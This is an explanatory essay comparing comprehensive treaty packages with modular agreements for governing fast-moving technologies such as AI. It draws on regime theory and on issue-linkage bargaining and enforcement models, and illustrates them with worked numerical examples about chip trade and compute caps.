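# Comprehensive packages and modular agreements in governing fast-moving technologies

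## Packages, modular agreements and four tests of robustness

States that want to govern a technology together have to decide how much to put into one agreement. They can negotiate a comprehensive package, which settles several issues together and which a state must accept or reject as a whole. Or they can negotiate modular agreements, narrow ones that a state can join, change or leave without affecting the others. Diplomats have used both forms for the sea, trade, weapons and the environment. Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI), as they set up institutions to test advanced systems and argue about which rules should bind the companies that build them.

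The law of the sea is the standard example of a package. In 1982 a United Nations conference adopted a single convention of 320 articles. It sets how far a country's waters reach, which ships may pass through straits, who controls the fish and oil within 200 miles of a coast, and who may mine the deep seabed. A state cannot accept the rules on straits and reject those on mining. The convention allows no reservations (statements by which a state opts out of part of a treaty) except where an article expressly permits them (United Nations, 2014).

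Governments have regulated weapons through separate treaties rather than one comprehensive convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has 193 parties, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on weapons threats. Another treaty, signed in Ottawa in 1997, bans anti-personnel landmines. The United States belongs to the chemical treaty but never joined the landmine treaty, as Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined the landmine treaty but have since left, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Poland's exit, the last, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The chemical weapons ban still binds all five. If one convention had covered every weapon, they could not have left the landmine ban without also leaving the chemical weapons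 ban.

### From one institution to loose fragments

Most agreements fall somewhere between these two, and political scientists' basic term for describing them is the regime, meaning the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states expect each other to follow in one area. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, trace this definition to the political scientist Stephen Krasner. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are general rights and duties, rules are specific commands and prohibitions, and procedures are the ways states reach collective decisions. Unlike an organisation, a regime has no staff and cannot act. Krasner also distinguished changes within a regime, which alter its rules or procedures, from changes to its principles or norms, which create a new regime.

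*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) places institutional arrangements on a continuum. A fully integrated institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules is at one end, and a set of institutions with no identifiable core and few or no links between them is at the other. Nested regimes, which have a core and a partial hierarchy, are near the integrated end. They include the framework convention with protocols, in which a general treaty sets aims and procedures, and separate protocols, which states join one by one, contain the specific duties. Governments protected the ozone layer in this way, with a convention concluded in Vienna and a protocol concluded in Montreal.

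Further along the continuum is the regime complex, a set of partly overlapping regimes on one subject with no authority ranking them. Raustiala and Victor developed the idea in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, a study of who owns seeds and plant genes. They found at least five clusters of agreements, made in different forums by different groups of states, and no agreed way to settle conflicts between them. AI governance is now at about this point on the continuum. According to the literature review in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper about a new body of that name, researchers have coded more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI and found a field without hierarchy, concentrated in Europe, in which the institutions' functions differ only weakly.

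A field crowded with institutions encourages forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give the answer one wants. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal) gives patent rules as an example. The World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious home for these rules, but the countries that generate most patents moved the subject to the World Trade Organization because it had better means of enforcement.

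### Bargain, text and administration

Arguments about packages often go wrong because "bundled" can mean three things. Negotiators may trade issues against each other in the bargain. The legal text may oblige a state to take everything or nothing. Or a single body may administer the result. Koremenos and colleagues already separate part of this: among the five dimensions along which they compare institutions, the scope of the issues covered is one and the centralisation of tasks is another. (The remaining three are membership, control and flexibility.)

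Negotiators use issue linkage when they make a deal on one issue depend on a deal on another. Its strictest form is the single undertaking, the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, and everyone accepts the whole. Spillover between issues exists whether or not anyone negotiates over it. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, call a spillover positive when cooperation on one issue helps states pursue their aims on another, and negative when it hinders them. The use of hydrofluorocarbons had a negative spillover. They served the ozone treaty by replacing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they are also potent greenhouse gases.

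The law of the sea is a package at two of the three levels, bargaining and text, but not in its administration. Treves, a judge of the tribunal that hears disputes under the convention, writes in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* that the conference sought a "package deal" on every issue, on groups of issues and on all of them as a whole. Administration is split among that tribunal, an authority in Jamaica that oversees the seabed, a commission that examines claims to the outer continental shelf, and the older International Maritime Organization, which keeps much of the work on shipping. States later added modules to the package, and a country can join one of them, the 1995 agreement on migratory fish stocks, without being a party to the convention.

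States could also deal with the subject in separate texts. The International Law Commission's *Law of the sea* records that 86 states met in Geneva in 1958 and adopted four conventions and an optional protocol on disputes, which covered much of the same ground. Governments could choose which of these to join, and by October 2003 the convention on the high seas had 62 parties and the one on fishing had 37.

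Legally independent agreements can also be linked. When the United States agreed to give India access to nuclear material and technology, India was not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the arrangement required new deals with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear exports. Keohane and Victor count it among their examples because it also cut India's expected emissions. The agreements were legally separate, but one could not go ahead without the other. Such linkage can make modular agreements less robust. A state may have the legal right to leave one treaty and keep another, but its partners may regard the two as a single exchange and respond by dropping both.

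Administration can also vary independently of the treaty text. The World Bank manages money for several environmental agreements that have different parties and rules. The chemical weapons treaty is narrow, but it has a dedicated organisation, the OPCW, with 193 member states, so it combines a modular text with quite centralised administration. Whether to have one AI agency is therefore a separate question from whether to have one AI treaty, and a government can sensibly answer yes to one and no to the other.

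### Why fast-moving technology makes the choice harder

All of this would also apply to fisheries or customs duties. A fast-changing technology adds difficulties, some of which favour comprehensive packages and others modular agreements.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that states took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and another eight to bring it into force. During such a delay, the companies and states that already have a technology keep using it, and their habits can become accepted practice before any rule exists. Specific treaty terms can also fall behind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how much notice a state should give before leaving a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI. If a country outside the treaty starts building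 a large data centre, members need to be free to respond before it is finished. The quickest such construction so far took around four months, so Finke proposes four months' notice, which is shorter than the period in most of the 86 agreements used for comparison. If builders get faster, that notice period will be too long.

The facts are also uncertain, and scholars disagree about which form of agreement suits that uncertainty. Cihon and colleagues cite research that associates uncertainty with somewhat more centralised regimes, and they see value in one body with the authority to look ahead and act on what it finds. Keohane and Victor conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that a loose set of regimes is better when knowledge and policy are changing, because states can revise one part without reopening the rest. Finke adds that a government's view of the risks and benefits of AI probably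 changes more quickly than its view of other policy matters, so it will want a plausible way out before it signs.

A few states and firms also hold most of the capability. Finke puts American AI models around seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest state. Drawing on the history of earlier technologies, Cihon and colleagues observe that centralised regimes are hard to build when a few states have clearly unequal stakes or when private industry knows much more than governments do, and they think both conditions hold for AI. An agreement that needs only a few signatures is easier to negotiate than one that needs a hundred. But any one of the few parties needed can make it fail by staying out, and the leader has the least reason to accept a limit that freezes its lead or gives it away.

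### Four tests of robustness

Hasenclever and colleagues distinguish a regime's effectiveness from its robustness. A regime is effective if its members keep its rules and it achieves its purpose, and robust if it lasts when outside conditions turn against it. This sense of robustness is too narrow for comparing forms of agreement because it only applies to agreements that exist, which leaves out packages that collapse during negotiations. A fair comparison needs four tests.

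The test of conclusion is whether states reached the agreement and whether the states whose conduct creates the problem joined it. A large number of other parties does not make up for their absence. The landmine treaty had 166 parties before the recent withdrawals, but the United States was not among them.

The adaptation test is whether the parties could change the rules quickly enough to keep up with the technology. An amendment that takes ten years may be quick enough for shipping lanes but too slow for software. In Krasner's terms, the parties pass this test if they can alter rules and procedures without renegotiating the principles.

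An agreement passes the survival test if it outlasted a major exit or the failure of a linked deal, and the effect test if it changed behaviour. Compliance alone does not show effect, because a state can comply fully with a rule that requires only what it would have done anyway.

An agreement can do well on one test because it does badly on another. Negotiators often win more signatures by asking for less, which Cihon and colleagues discuss as a dilemma between breadth and depth. Such an agreement passes the test of conclusion but may fail the test of effect. Some agreements survive because they are harmless, but a weak central body that survives can stand in the way of a better one. Strict amendment rules let the parties rely on the bargain but make it hard to update, and Treves judges that the law of the sea convention favours stability over adaptability in this way.

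Exit is the most awkward case. Finke argues that states are likely to prefer a treaty they can leave, and that a state with no lawful way out is more likely to break the rules. So an exit clause makes a treaty easier to conclude and may improve compliance, but it also weakens the limit the treaty sets. If AI developers are confident that a treaty will lapse on a fixed date, they can spend the years before then preparing to race ahead once it ends.

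The comparison also depends on what is counted. A package is one agreement that passes or fails as a whole. If four of ten narrow treaties on the same subject succeed, an observer can call that a robust result or a 60 per cent failure. A fair comparison sets the package against the entire set of treaties, including those that were never concluded. These leave few traces in the records, while the famous collapse of a package is hard to overlook.

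### Three positions

People who favour packages point out that states want different things. A coastal state may care most about fish and a naval power about straits. If each issue is negotiated separately, some state loses and refuses to agree, whereas a package lets each state concede something it cares less about to get what it wants. Treves describes this at the sea conference, where a government could accept articles it disliked because the whole package brought it more advantages than disadvantages. Linking issues may also help with enforcement, because a state will be more reluctant to break a safety rule if it would lose trade or technology as a result. On this view, separate agreements tend to cover the easy issues and leave out the hard ones.

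The argument for separate agreements is that packages can be slow to agree and can fail badly. Everyone must be satisfied on everything, so the slowest issue holds up the rest. Keohane and Victor (2011), in the published version of their climate paper, claim that a regime complex can do better than any politically feasible comprehensive regime. They are comparing the complex with the treaty states would really sign, which may be far weaker than the one reformers have in mind. They also attach conditions to the claim, and they saw little reason to expect the climate complex to cut emissions fast enough. Cihon and colleagues argue that when one regime covers many issues, a failure is likely to be severe, whereas a decentralised system fails to the same degree only if all its parts fail at once.

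Others doubt that the question has a general answer. Johnson and Urpelainen argue that the choice depends on the spillovers between issues, so it could differ between pairs of issues within the same technology. Cihon and colleagues emphasize design. They think a well-built central body covering a coherent set of AI issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". On this view, choosing a form for AI requires first asking whether a cap on computing power can work without a deal on chip exports, and whether either would work better if tied to rules on deepfakes.

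## Bargaining models: when tying issues together helps

Diplomats have long traded concessions across subjects, and since the late 1970s economists have tried to work out when this helps. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi 2018) distinguishes three kinds of issue linkage, using terms from the economist Giovanni Maggi. Negotiation linkage means settling several issues in a single bargain, which affects whether states sign. Enforcement linkage means answering a breach on one issue with penalties on another, which affects whether states comply after signing. Participation linkage means using the benefits of one agreement to draw states into a different one. A package can do well at getting states to sign and badly at getting them to comply, or the reverse.

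### Trading a loss on one issue for a gain on another

*An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) treats negotiators as traders who swap things they value differently. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works.

Country A makes advanced AI chips and country B has large AI laboratories. Under an inspection deal, B admits foreign inspectors to its laboratories, which is worth +6 to A and −2 to B. Under a chip deal, A loosens its export controls, which is worth −2 to A and +5 to B. Having no deal is worth zero to each. If the two governments negotiate the deals separately, both fail, because each would leave one side worse off. If they combine them, A gains 4 and B gains 3, and both sign.

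The package's joint surplus is the sum of the surpluses from the two deals, 4 from inspections and 3 from chips. Linking them helps because the winner of each deal would otherwise have no way to compensate the loser. Cash would work as well. A could pay B 3 for the inspections, leaving A with +3 and B with +1, without negotiating over chips. Conconi notes that governments rarely pay each other directly, so they use concessions on other issues instead. The argument for packages is therefore weaker where states have a fund or some other accepted way to pay.

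Now A proposes to add a rule on liability for harm done by AI systems, worth +1 to A and −4 to B. The package of three would be worth 5 to A and −1 to B. B rejects all of it, and A loses the 4 it could have had from the first two issues. This rule lowers the joint surplus, but B can also reject a package when the added rule raises it. If the liability rule were worth +5 to A and −4 to B, B would still lose 1 from the full package and refuse it. Sebenius (1983) makes the general point in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, which is the range of terms that both sides prefer to having no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it. Removing an issue can have any of the same effects.

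A negotiator who still wants the liability rule has to find something else to give B. Packages tend to grow this way, and larger ones take more work to assemble. If each issue can be in or out, three issues allow 8 possible packages, ten allow 1,024, and twenty allow more than a million. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2004) credit the basic idea of linkage to Tollison and Willett and to Sebenius, and add that both works also stressed its transaction costs. Those costs rise with the number of countries and issues. Conconi thinks this can explain why states link issues more often in regional agreements than in worldwide ones.

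Linkage can also be coercive. Tollison and Willett observed that most of the well-publicised proposals of their day came from countries trying to use their bargaining or veto power in one area to gain leverage in another. President Nixon's administration got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying this to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. In the example, suppose B already buys chips freely, which is worth +5 to it, and A threatens to cut off the supply unless B admits inspectors. B gives in because 5 − 2 is better than nothing, but ends up worse off than before the threat. This agreement looks the same on paper as the voluntary one, but it is likely to last less well, since B would drop the inspections as soon as it found another supplier.

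Linkage also affects how the gains are divided, so states disagree about it even when all of them could gain. Conconi describes a model by Copeland in which countries negotiate over both trade and global pollution. Countries that export pollution-intensive goods want a binding free-trade agreement first, because it commits them to polluting more and so strengthens their bargaining position in later talks on pollution. Countries that import those goods want to settle both issues together. A dispute over whether to negotiate a package can therefore be about who bears the burden of the agreement. Linkage may also harm countries outside the agreement. In another model in Conconi's survey, a large country offers a small one low tariffs in return for concessions on labour or environmental standards. The large country then has a reason to raise its tariffs on everyone else, because that makes the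 low tariffs more valuable to the small country.

Once the inspection and chip package is in force, its survival depends on both halves keeping their value. If B learns to make good chips at home and the chip deal falls in value to +1 for B, the whole package is worth −1 to B, and B will want to leave. If B does leave, little is lost compared with a modular approach, since neither deal would have existed alone. The danger is greater when a package includes an agreement that could have existed alone.

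### Pooling the punishment

No higher authority can force states to keep their promises, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side must expect to lose more by cheating than it gains. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied the same problem among firms that meet in several markets and want to keep prices high in all of them. Colluding firms cannot sue a firm that cheats, either. Economists later reinterpreted the firms as countries and the markets as policy areas.

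Suppose two states each gain G every year while both cooperate. A state that cheats takes a one-time gain T, but from the next year the other side stops cooperating for good. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on next year compared with this year. The future gains a cheating state loses are then worth dG + d²G + d³G + …, which equals d/(1−d) times G. Cooperation holds if T is no larger than this sum. If d = 0.8, the sum is 4G, so T can be at most four years' worth of gains.

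Suppose the states have an agreement on open trade in chips, with G = 3 and T = 6, and are considering a cap on the computing power used to train AI systems, with G = 1 and T = 8. The cap is tempting to break because secretly exceeding it brings a large, immediate advantage. If the two agreements are linked, a breach of either ends both. A state that expects to lose both will cheat on both, so the gains from cheating add up as well.

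| Case | Yearly gain G | Future loss (4 × G) | Gain from cheating T | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip trade alone | 3 | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| Computing cap alone | 1 | 4 | 8 | No |
| Both, linked | 4 | 16 | 14 | Yes |
| Chip trade alone, after its value falls | 2 | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Both, linked, after the fall | 3 | 12 | 14 | No |

The chip agreement has 6 to spare and the cap is 4 short. Economists call the spare amount slack enforcing power, and linking the two agreements lets it cover the cap's shortfall. This is the best theoretical argument for a comprehensive package on a dangerous technology, because the limits that matter most for safety are often the ones states are most tempted to break.

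The last two rows show the drawback of linkage. If both countries build chip factories and the yearly gain from trade falls from 3 to 2, the linked deal collapses, although the chip agreement alone would have survived. The chip agreement lasts on its own if its yearly gain is at least 1.5, but within the package the gain must be at least 2.5. Linkage therefore ends an agreement that would otherwise have lasted when the gain falls between those figures. The parties end up worse off than they would have been with separate agreements, whereas in the bargaining example a broken package left them where separate talks would have.

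A fall in d has the same effect. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, builds d from the weight governments put on the future and the probability that the relationship lasts another period. Even a patient government will have a low d if it expects a technology to change the whole relationship soon. If d falls to 0.75, the multiplier drops to 3. The chip agreement still holds alone, with 9 against 6, but the original package fails, with 12 against 14.

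*Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) explains the theory with a numerical example that shows the same pattern. Two firms sell identical products in two markets. In one, the next period counts for d, and the firms can keep prices high if d is at least 0.5. In the other, the next period counts for only d², so d must be at least 0.707. If the firms link the two markets, the condition becomes d + d² ≥ 1, which holds when d is at least 0.618. Linkage therefore lets firms with a d between 0.618 and 0.707 keep prices high in the harder market too. Firms with a d between 0.5 and 0.618 cannot keep prices high in both markets, though they could still do so in the easier one.

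Linking issues in this way gains nothing if the countries are alike, the issues are alike and the payoffs do not interact, because the temptation to cheat grows exactly as fast as the punishment. Bernheim and Whinston proved this irrelevance result, and Conconi restates it for governments. With two copies of the computing cap, a country would gain 16 from cheating and lose 8 in the future, the same ratio as with one copy. A package made up only of hard safety limits would have no slack in one agreement to help enforce another.

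### Does linkage create enforcement or only move it?

*Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) models two countries facing many repeated dilemmas. It finds that a single "grand international agreement" is generally best, because it pools the slack from every issue, and that rules against linking can only do harm, with one exception discussed below. The result differs from the collapse in the table because Spagnolo's countries choose the best design for the conditions they face. If the yearly gain from chip trade fell to 2, they would choose a design that kept the chip trade and gave up the cap. Real governments may instead be bound by a treaty that allows no partial exit and takes ten years to amend. Linkage is dangerous mainly when states cannot undo it in time, so a package that spells out how its parts separate keeps much of the benefit at less risk.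 It does lose some deterrence, because a state that expects to keep the chip trade after breaking the cap has less to fear.

Limão asks where the extra enforcement comes from. In this model, two similar countries trade two goods whose production pollutes, and each is tempted to set tariffs too high and pollution taxes too low. Without linkage, cheating on tariffs brings retaliation only on tariffs, but with linkage, cheating on either policy can bring retaliation on both. The result depends on whether the two policies affect each other in the governments' calculations. If they are independent, as with car tariffs and whaling rules, linkage only moves enforcement from one to the other. Environmental standards rise, but so do tariffs, because some of the threat of retaliation that had kept tariffs down now supports the standards. The table above leaves out this rise in tariffs because it treats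 cooperation as all or nothing, while tariffs can go up a little at a time.

Linkage creates new enforcement if cheating on one issue lowers the gain from cheating on the other. Using the table's numbers, if breaking both deals at once brought 11 instead of the full 14, the package would hold even after the value of chip trade had fallen, because keeping it would still bring 12. Limão finds that this can happen with tariffs and pollution taxes, but only when the pollution crosses borders, governments care a lot about it, and industries that compete with imports are not politically powerful. Poorer countries that put less weight on pollution are unlikely to benefit, and they are often the ones that others want to bring in. Limão also shows that some governments may decline to link issues even where linkage would raise total welfare, because changing the system costs something or because domestic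 groups that would lose vote against it.

Spagnolo finds an exception to the grand agreement in the opposite case, where a government gains more from cheating on both issues together than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone. Separate treaties do not remove this danger by themselves, since a government can break both at once. Separation helps if the government has handed each issue to an independent national agency, as many do with central banks, so that no single office can order both breaches. If combining the treaties would make that division of power impossible, and the issues have similar enforcing power so that pooling gains little, the combined agreement can do worse than separate ones. Where governments can have both independent agencies and linkage, Spagnolo finds that they reinforce each other, because the agencies make cheating less profitable and linkage makes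 the punishment heavier.

### Suspicion without proof

These calculations assume that each side sees what the other did. Thomas drops the assumption for firms. A firm whose sales suddenly fall cannot tell whether a rival undercut it or customers stayed away, so it must sometimes punish an innocent rival, because otherwise rivals could cheat without consequence. Suppose each of two markets has a one in four chance of a slump that looks like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, they keep cooperating in both with probability 9/16, in just one with probability 6/16, and in neither with probability 1/16. If a slump in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance of keeping both is still 9/16, but the firms can no longer keep just one, and the chance of keeping neither rises to 7/16.

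Partial failure is no longer possible, and total failure is seven times as likely. Of the models' results, this one most clearly illustrates the worry that treaty packages fail badly, and it holds even when every party acts in good faith.

Thomas considers that rule too crude and looks for the best one the firms could adopt. Under the better rules, firms go easier on a bad result in one market and punish severely only when both look bad. Linkage then raises profits in some cases but, unexpectedly, only if the signals are noisy enough. If slumps are rare, a firm can cheat in one market, count on the other looking healthy, and blame bad luck. Linking a fully visible market to one that is not may gain nothing, because the visible market never produces the second bad signal needed to trigger the severe punishment.

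A treaty would be in that position if it tied a count of chip shipments, which inspectors can check, to a promise about secret training runs, which they may not be able to check. The threat of losing the chip trade might be stronger than the shipment terms require and still do little to keep the parties to their promise about training runs. If the parties had agreed that one suspected breach ends all cooperation, every false alarm would also harm the chip trade.

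### Which way the spillovers run

In Johnson and Urpelainen's model, negative spillovers between regimes favour integration, while positive spillovers favour separation. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since regimes that help each other have so much in common.

Suppose two regimes are each worth 5 to their members. If each also does 4 worth of damage to the other's aims, running both without coordination yields 5 + 5 − 4 − 4 = 2, less than running either one alone. States that care about the damaged aim have good reason to resist the regime that damages it. A joint regime can do better by weighing the two aims against each other and adjusting both. If each regime instead adds 4 to the other, running both without coordination yields 18. Members get this benefit without a joint agreement, and merging the regimes would require more negotiation and let trouble in one spread to the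 other.

The argument for separation is the less secure of the two. Negotiators may ignore benefits that fall outside their regime, so separate regimes that help each other will probably do too little. By the usual reasoning in economics, a joint regime would correct that as well. Separation is better only if this shortfall is smaller than the drawbacks and risks of merging. It might not be when the regimes have enough slack to share, as with the chip trade and the computing cap.

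Johnson and Urpelainen compared their prediction with six pairs of environmental regimes. Only one pair, ozone and climate, had a negative spillover, which was caused by hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). States did the most to integrate that pair, and they kept regimes with positive spillovers separate.

The pattern fits, but one negative case is weak evidence. If states had integrated one of the six pairs for an unrelated reason, there would still be a one in six chance that it was the pair the theory predicts. All six pairs come from environmental policy, where the parties mostly want the same outcome and argue about cost, while rivals in a military technology may not want the same outcome. The integration also fell well short of a comprehensive package, since the ozone and climate treaties remain legally separate, so the case is better evidence for coordinating two agreements than for merging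 them.

The direction of a spillover can also change with the technology. The older chemicals that HFCs replaced were powerful greenhouse gases too, so phasing them out helped the climate, but replacing them with HFCs harmed it. In AI governance, a regime that opens laboratories to foreign inspectors could work against one that protects AI models from theft, so under this model the two belong in one negotiation. A shared system for reporting accidents would only help the bodies that write technical standards, so it could remain separate from them.

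### Piecemeal or all at once

Even when states know which issues they want to settle, they must choose whether to settle them all at once. In the standard economic model of bargaining, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a single pie, and both lose from delay. Economists often apply this model to many issues by treating them as one large pie. *The Game of Negotiations*, a paper on the order in which parties take up issues, explains that this shortcut requires every offer to cover all the issues, the other side to accept or reject the whole offer, and nobody to carry out any part until everything is settled. These conditions are nearly the same as the single undertaking, so a model that assumes them can't be used to judge whether that rule is wise.

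Lang and Rosenthal (2001), in *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?*, dropped the requirement that every offer cover every issue. They concluded that partial offers are sometimes sensible in realistic settings, and that the requirement may hurt one side or both. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) favors packages. It compares negotiating all the issues as a package, in parallel, or one after another, for two parties who face deadlines and lose value by waiting, and finds that the package is best for both. In that model the issues are perfect substitutes, meaning that each party cares only about its total score and will always accept less on one issue for enough on another. That assumption suits tariffs and money better than matters a government regards as vital. If a state will not give up control of its strongest AI systems for any concession on other issues, a package cannot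 trade one for the other.

Settling easy issues first can make harder issues more difficult to resolve, although some practitioners advise it because quick agreement builds trust and momentum. Suppose an easy issue is worth +1 to A and +3 to B, and the inspection deal is still worth +6 to A and −2 to B. Together they give A 7 and B 1, so both would sign. If they settle the easy issue first, B already has its 3 and has no reason to accept the inspections. Early agreement on voluntary standards or joint research could likewise use up concessions needed for a harder bargain later. These models leave out trust, so they cannot show whether the trust gained would outweigh that loss.

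Bargaining is harder when new issues keep arising, as they do with a fast-moving technology. Negotiators who settle today's issue in full avoid delay but have less to trade when the next one arises. Waiting would let them trade across both issues, but the technology would go unregulated in the meantime. A partial agreement reduces both problems by settling what is urgent and deliberately leaving some terms open. A framework convention with protocols can work this way if states hold back some attractive concessions for later negotiations.

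### What the models leave out

Spagnolo's model leaves out the transaction, bureaucratic and complexity costs of linking issues. This favours the grand agreement, because those costs are the main argument against it. The model also assumes two countries, each a single rational player with full information. Other models relax one or another of these assumptions, but rarely several at once, so none in this group represents a conference of 190 states with domestic parliaments and an uncertain technology. Sebenius warns that unintended complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and the need for information can upset the models' results.

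Most of these models also leave out companies. In Limão's model, lobbies affect how much a government values a tariff, but they do not own the technology or know more about it than the officials writing the rules. A government that promises to cap computing power is making a promise about the conduct of firms it may be unable to observe. The gain from cheating then goes partly to the firm while the state bears the punishment, so a single T and a single G no longer describe anyone's choice.

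The threat behind enforcement linkage is doubtful for a different reason. After a breach of the computing cap, the injured state is supposed to give up the chip trade as well, which hurts it too, so it would be tempted to forgive, and the cheat may count on this. Limão acknowledges that a government may not carry out its threat, and expects that allowing for renegotiation would reduce the cooperation either regime can sustain but not change the character of the results. Governments do sometimes retaliate across subjects. The World Trade Organization authorised Ecuador to ignore some of its intellectual property obligations to the European Union in a dispute about bananas.

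Finally, these models keep payoffs fixed from year to year. The weight on the future can reflect the chance that the whole relationship ends, but not one issue steadily losing value while another grows more tempting. With the figures used here, the linked deal survives if the yearly value of chip trade falls from 3 to 2.5, but breaks if it falls any further. A modest advance in one country's chip industry could push the value below 2.5, and the negotiators would have to anticipate that when writing the treaty.

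## Theories of overlapping institutions

In the bargaining models, negotiators choose freely which issues to link. In practice, several treaties and organisations usually already deal with their subject. According to *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009), more than 700 multilateral environmental agreements were in force by the late 2000s, most of which had evolved independently. Political scientists have therefore developed a separate body of theory about what happens when institutions overlap and none outranks the others.

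### Rules without a ranking

Raustiala and Victor introduced the idea of a regime complex in 2004 because they were dissatisfied that most research studied each regime in isolation, usually a treaty with its own organisation. This approach became harder to defend as treaties multiplied and began to reach into domestic matters such as patents and food safety.

"The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources" (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) makes four predictions about subjects that several regimes govern at once. First, existing rules will limit what negotiators can write into new ones. Second, governments will shop for the forum that suits them, and a single government may support conflicting rules because its trade ministers represent it in one forum and its environment ministers in another. Third, contradictions will build up at the "joints" between regimes, since international law gives no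 treaty general precedence over the rest. Negotiators try to prevent this with savings clauses, which declare that a new treaty leaves duties under an older one intact, though lawyers disagree about whether such clauses work. Fourth, governments will settle many contradictions in practice by agreeing on broad wording and trying out interpretations, and will negotiate a new treaty only when easier remedies fail.

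Raustiala and Victor's case, the control of plant genes, also allowed a comparison of broad and narrow negotiations. The broad ones usually produced an agreement even when views clashed, but it was often vague and put off the dispute. Specialised forums agreed quickly when the main parties wanted the same thing and otherwise did little. Raustiala and Victor attribute the broad talks' success in reaching agreement to public deadlines and to the difficulty of holding up so many other issues. Trading one issue for another, which the bargaining models emphasise, was not critical. This is only one subject, but it suggests that negotiators can conclude a package for reasons that add little to its effect.

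### Keohane and Victor's case for a loose set of regimes

Keohane and Victor tried to explain why governments worked for two decades to build one climate regime but ended up with many. They expect a comprehensive regime only where nearly all the most powerful states want much the same thing across a broad subject. World trade came close to this for decades, because the rules brought each member large benefits of its own.

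Climate change does not meet that condition, and it also involves several different problems. Each country would like to leave emission cuts to the others, so a treaty on emissions has to push states to act. Reflecting sunlight away from the earth might be easy enough for one state to do alone, so a treaty on that would have to restrain states. A single set of rules can hardly do both.

Diverging interests also contribute to fragmentation. States with similar aims form clubs and keep the benefits for members, and a comprehensive regime may not offer them enough to justify the concessions it would require. But the leading states also want some links between the clubs, for example between carbon markets and payments to reluctant countries, which keeps the arrangement from fragmenting completely. Countries also become interested in a problem at different times. The early ones build institutions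 to suit themselves and later have little reason to rebuild something that works passably well.

Uncertainty makes a single design even harder to achieve, because governments do not know what other governments are willing and able to carry out. Keohane and Victor think arranging every connection between the problems in advance would be prohibitively complicated.

They claim that the result is flexible across issues and adaptable over time. States can sign different sets of agreements, and rules can fit the problem they address. Governments can also try several approaches, keep those that work, and revise one part without reopening the rest. A comprehensive regime, by contrast, is a monopoly. Its supporters treat rival efforts as distractions, even when the rivals might do better, and its procedures can block useful changes. Kazakhstan, for example, spent more than a decade trying to join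 the Kyoto Protocol's group of industrialised countries so that it could take part in carbon markets.

Keohane and Victor concede that a comprehensive regime would probably be better if states could agree on one that was legitimate, adaptive and effective. They also accept that a fragmented set of institutions can lead to gridlock or a race to the bottom. Their argument therefore depends on a judgement about what is politically feasible, and nobody can observe the best package that states would have signed. Someone more optimistic about diplomacy could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer to hold out for a comprehensive package.

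Modular agreements may also affect whether a comprehensive package is feasible. Christina Davis, in one of the studies of overlapping regimes introduced by Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), finds that regional and single-issue trade deals weakened support for worldwide talks because they removed the easier issues and left fewer parties with a direct stake in success. If this is common, regime complexes help create the obstacles to comprehensive agreements that then seem to justify relying on separate ones.

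### Six criteria

The advantages are not automatic, so Keohane and Victor propose six criteria for judging a regime complex:

- Coherence: the parts are compatible and reinforce one another.
- Accountability: states, organisations and the public can hold those in charge to a standard and penalise them for missing it.
- Effectiveness: the rules are appropriate and members comply with them reasonably well.
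- Determinacy: anyone can readily find out what the rules require.
- Sustainability: only a large shock would destroy the arrangement or change it fundamentally.
- Epistemic quality: the rules fit scientific knowledge, the managers are accountable, and the institutions can revise their own rules.

The criteria of effectiveness, sustainability and epistemic quality roughly match the tests of effect, survival and adaptation, respectively. None of the criteria matches the test of conclusion, even though a set of agreements may leave out the states or issues that matter most.

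The criteria can also conflict. Keohane and Victor value determinacy because firms need to know the rules before they make long-term investments, but rules that governments revise often are harder to plan around. They assign no weights to the six criteria, so two observers could give a complex the same score on each one and still disagree about its overall quality. They judge that the climate complex of 1997 to 2008, which the Kyoto Protocol's institutions dominated, does badly on all six.

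### Forum shopping and deliberate contradiction

Alter and Meunier examine how governments exploit overlap between institutions. Governments can forum shop for a single decision, or they can move a subject between institutions to change the wider system of rules, which is called regime shifting. They can also create a rule in one institution that contradicts a rule in another, a tactic Raustiala and Victor named strategic inconsistency.

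A government that dislikes a treaty duty but lacks the votes to repeal it can persuade a friendlier organisation to adopt a contrary rule. If neither rule has precedence, the government can cite the new one to justify ignoring the old one. The contradiction can also put the subject back on the agenda, since other states want to know which rule applies, and the government may eventually get the change it could not win by a vote.

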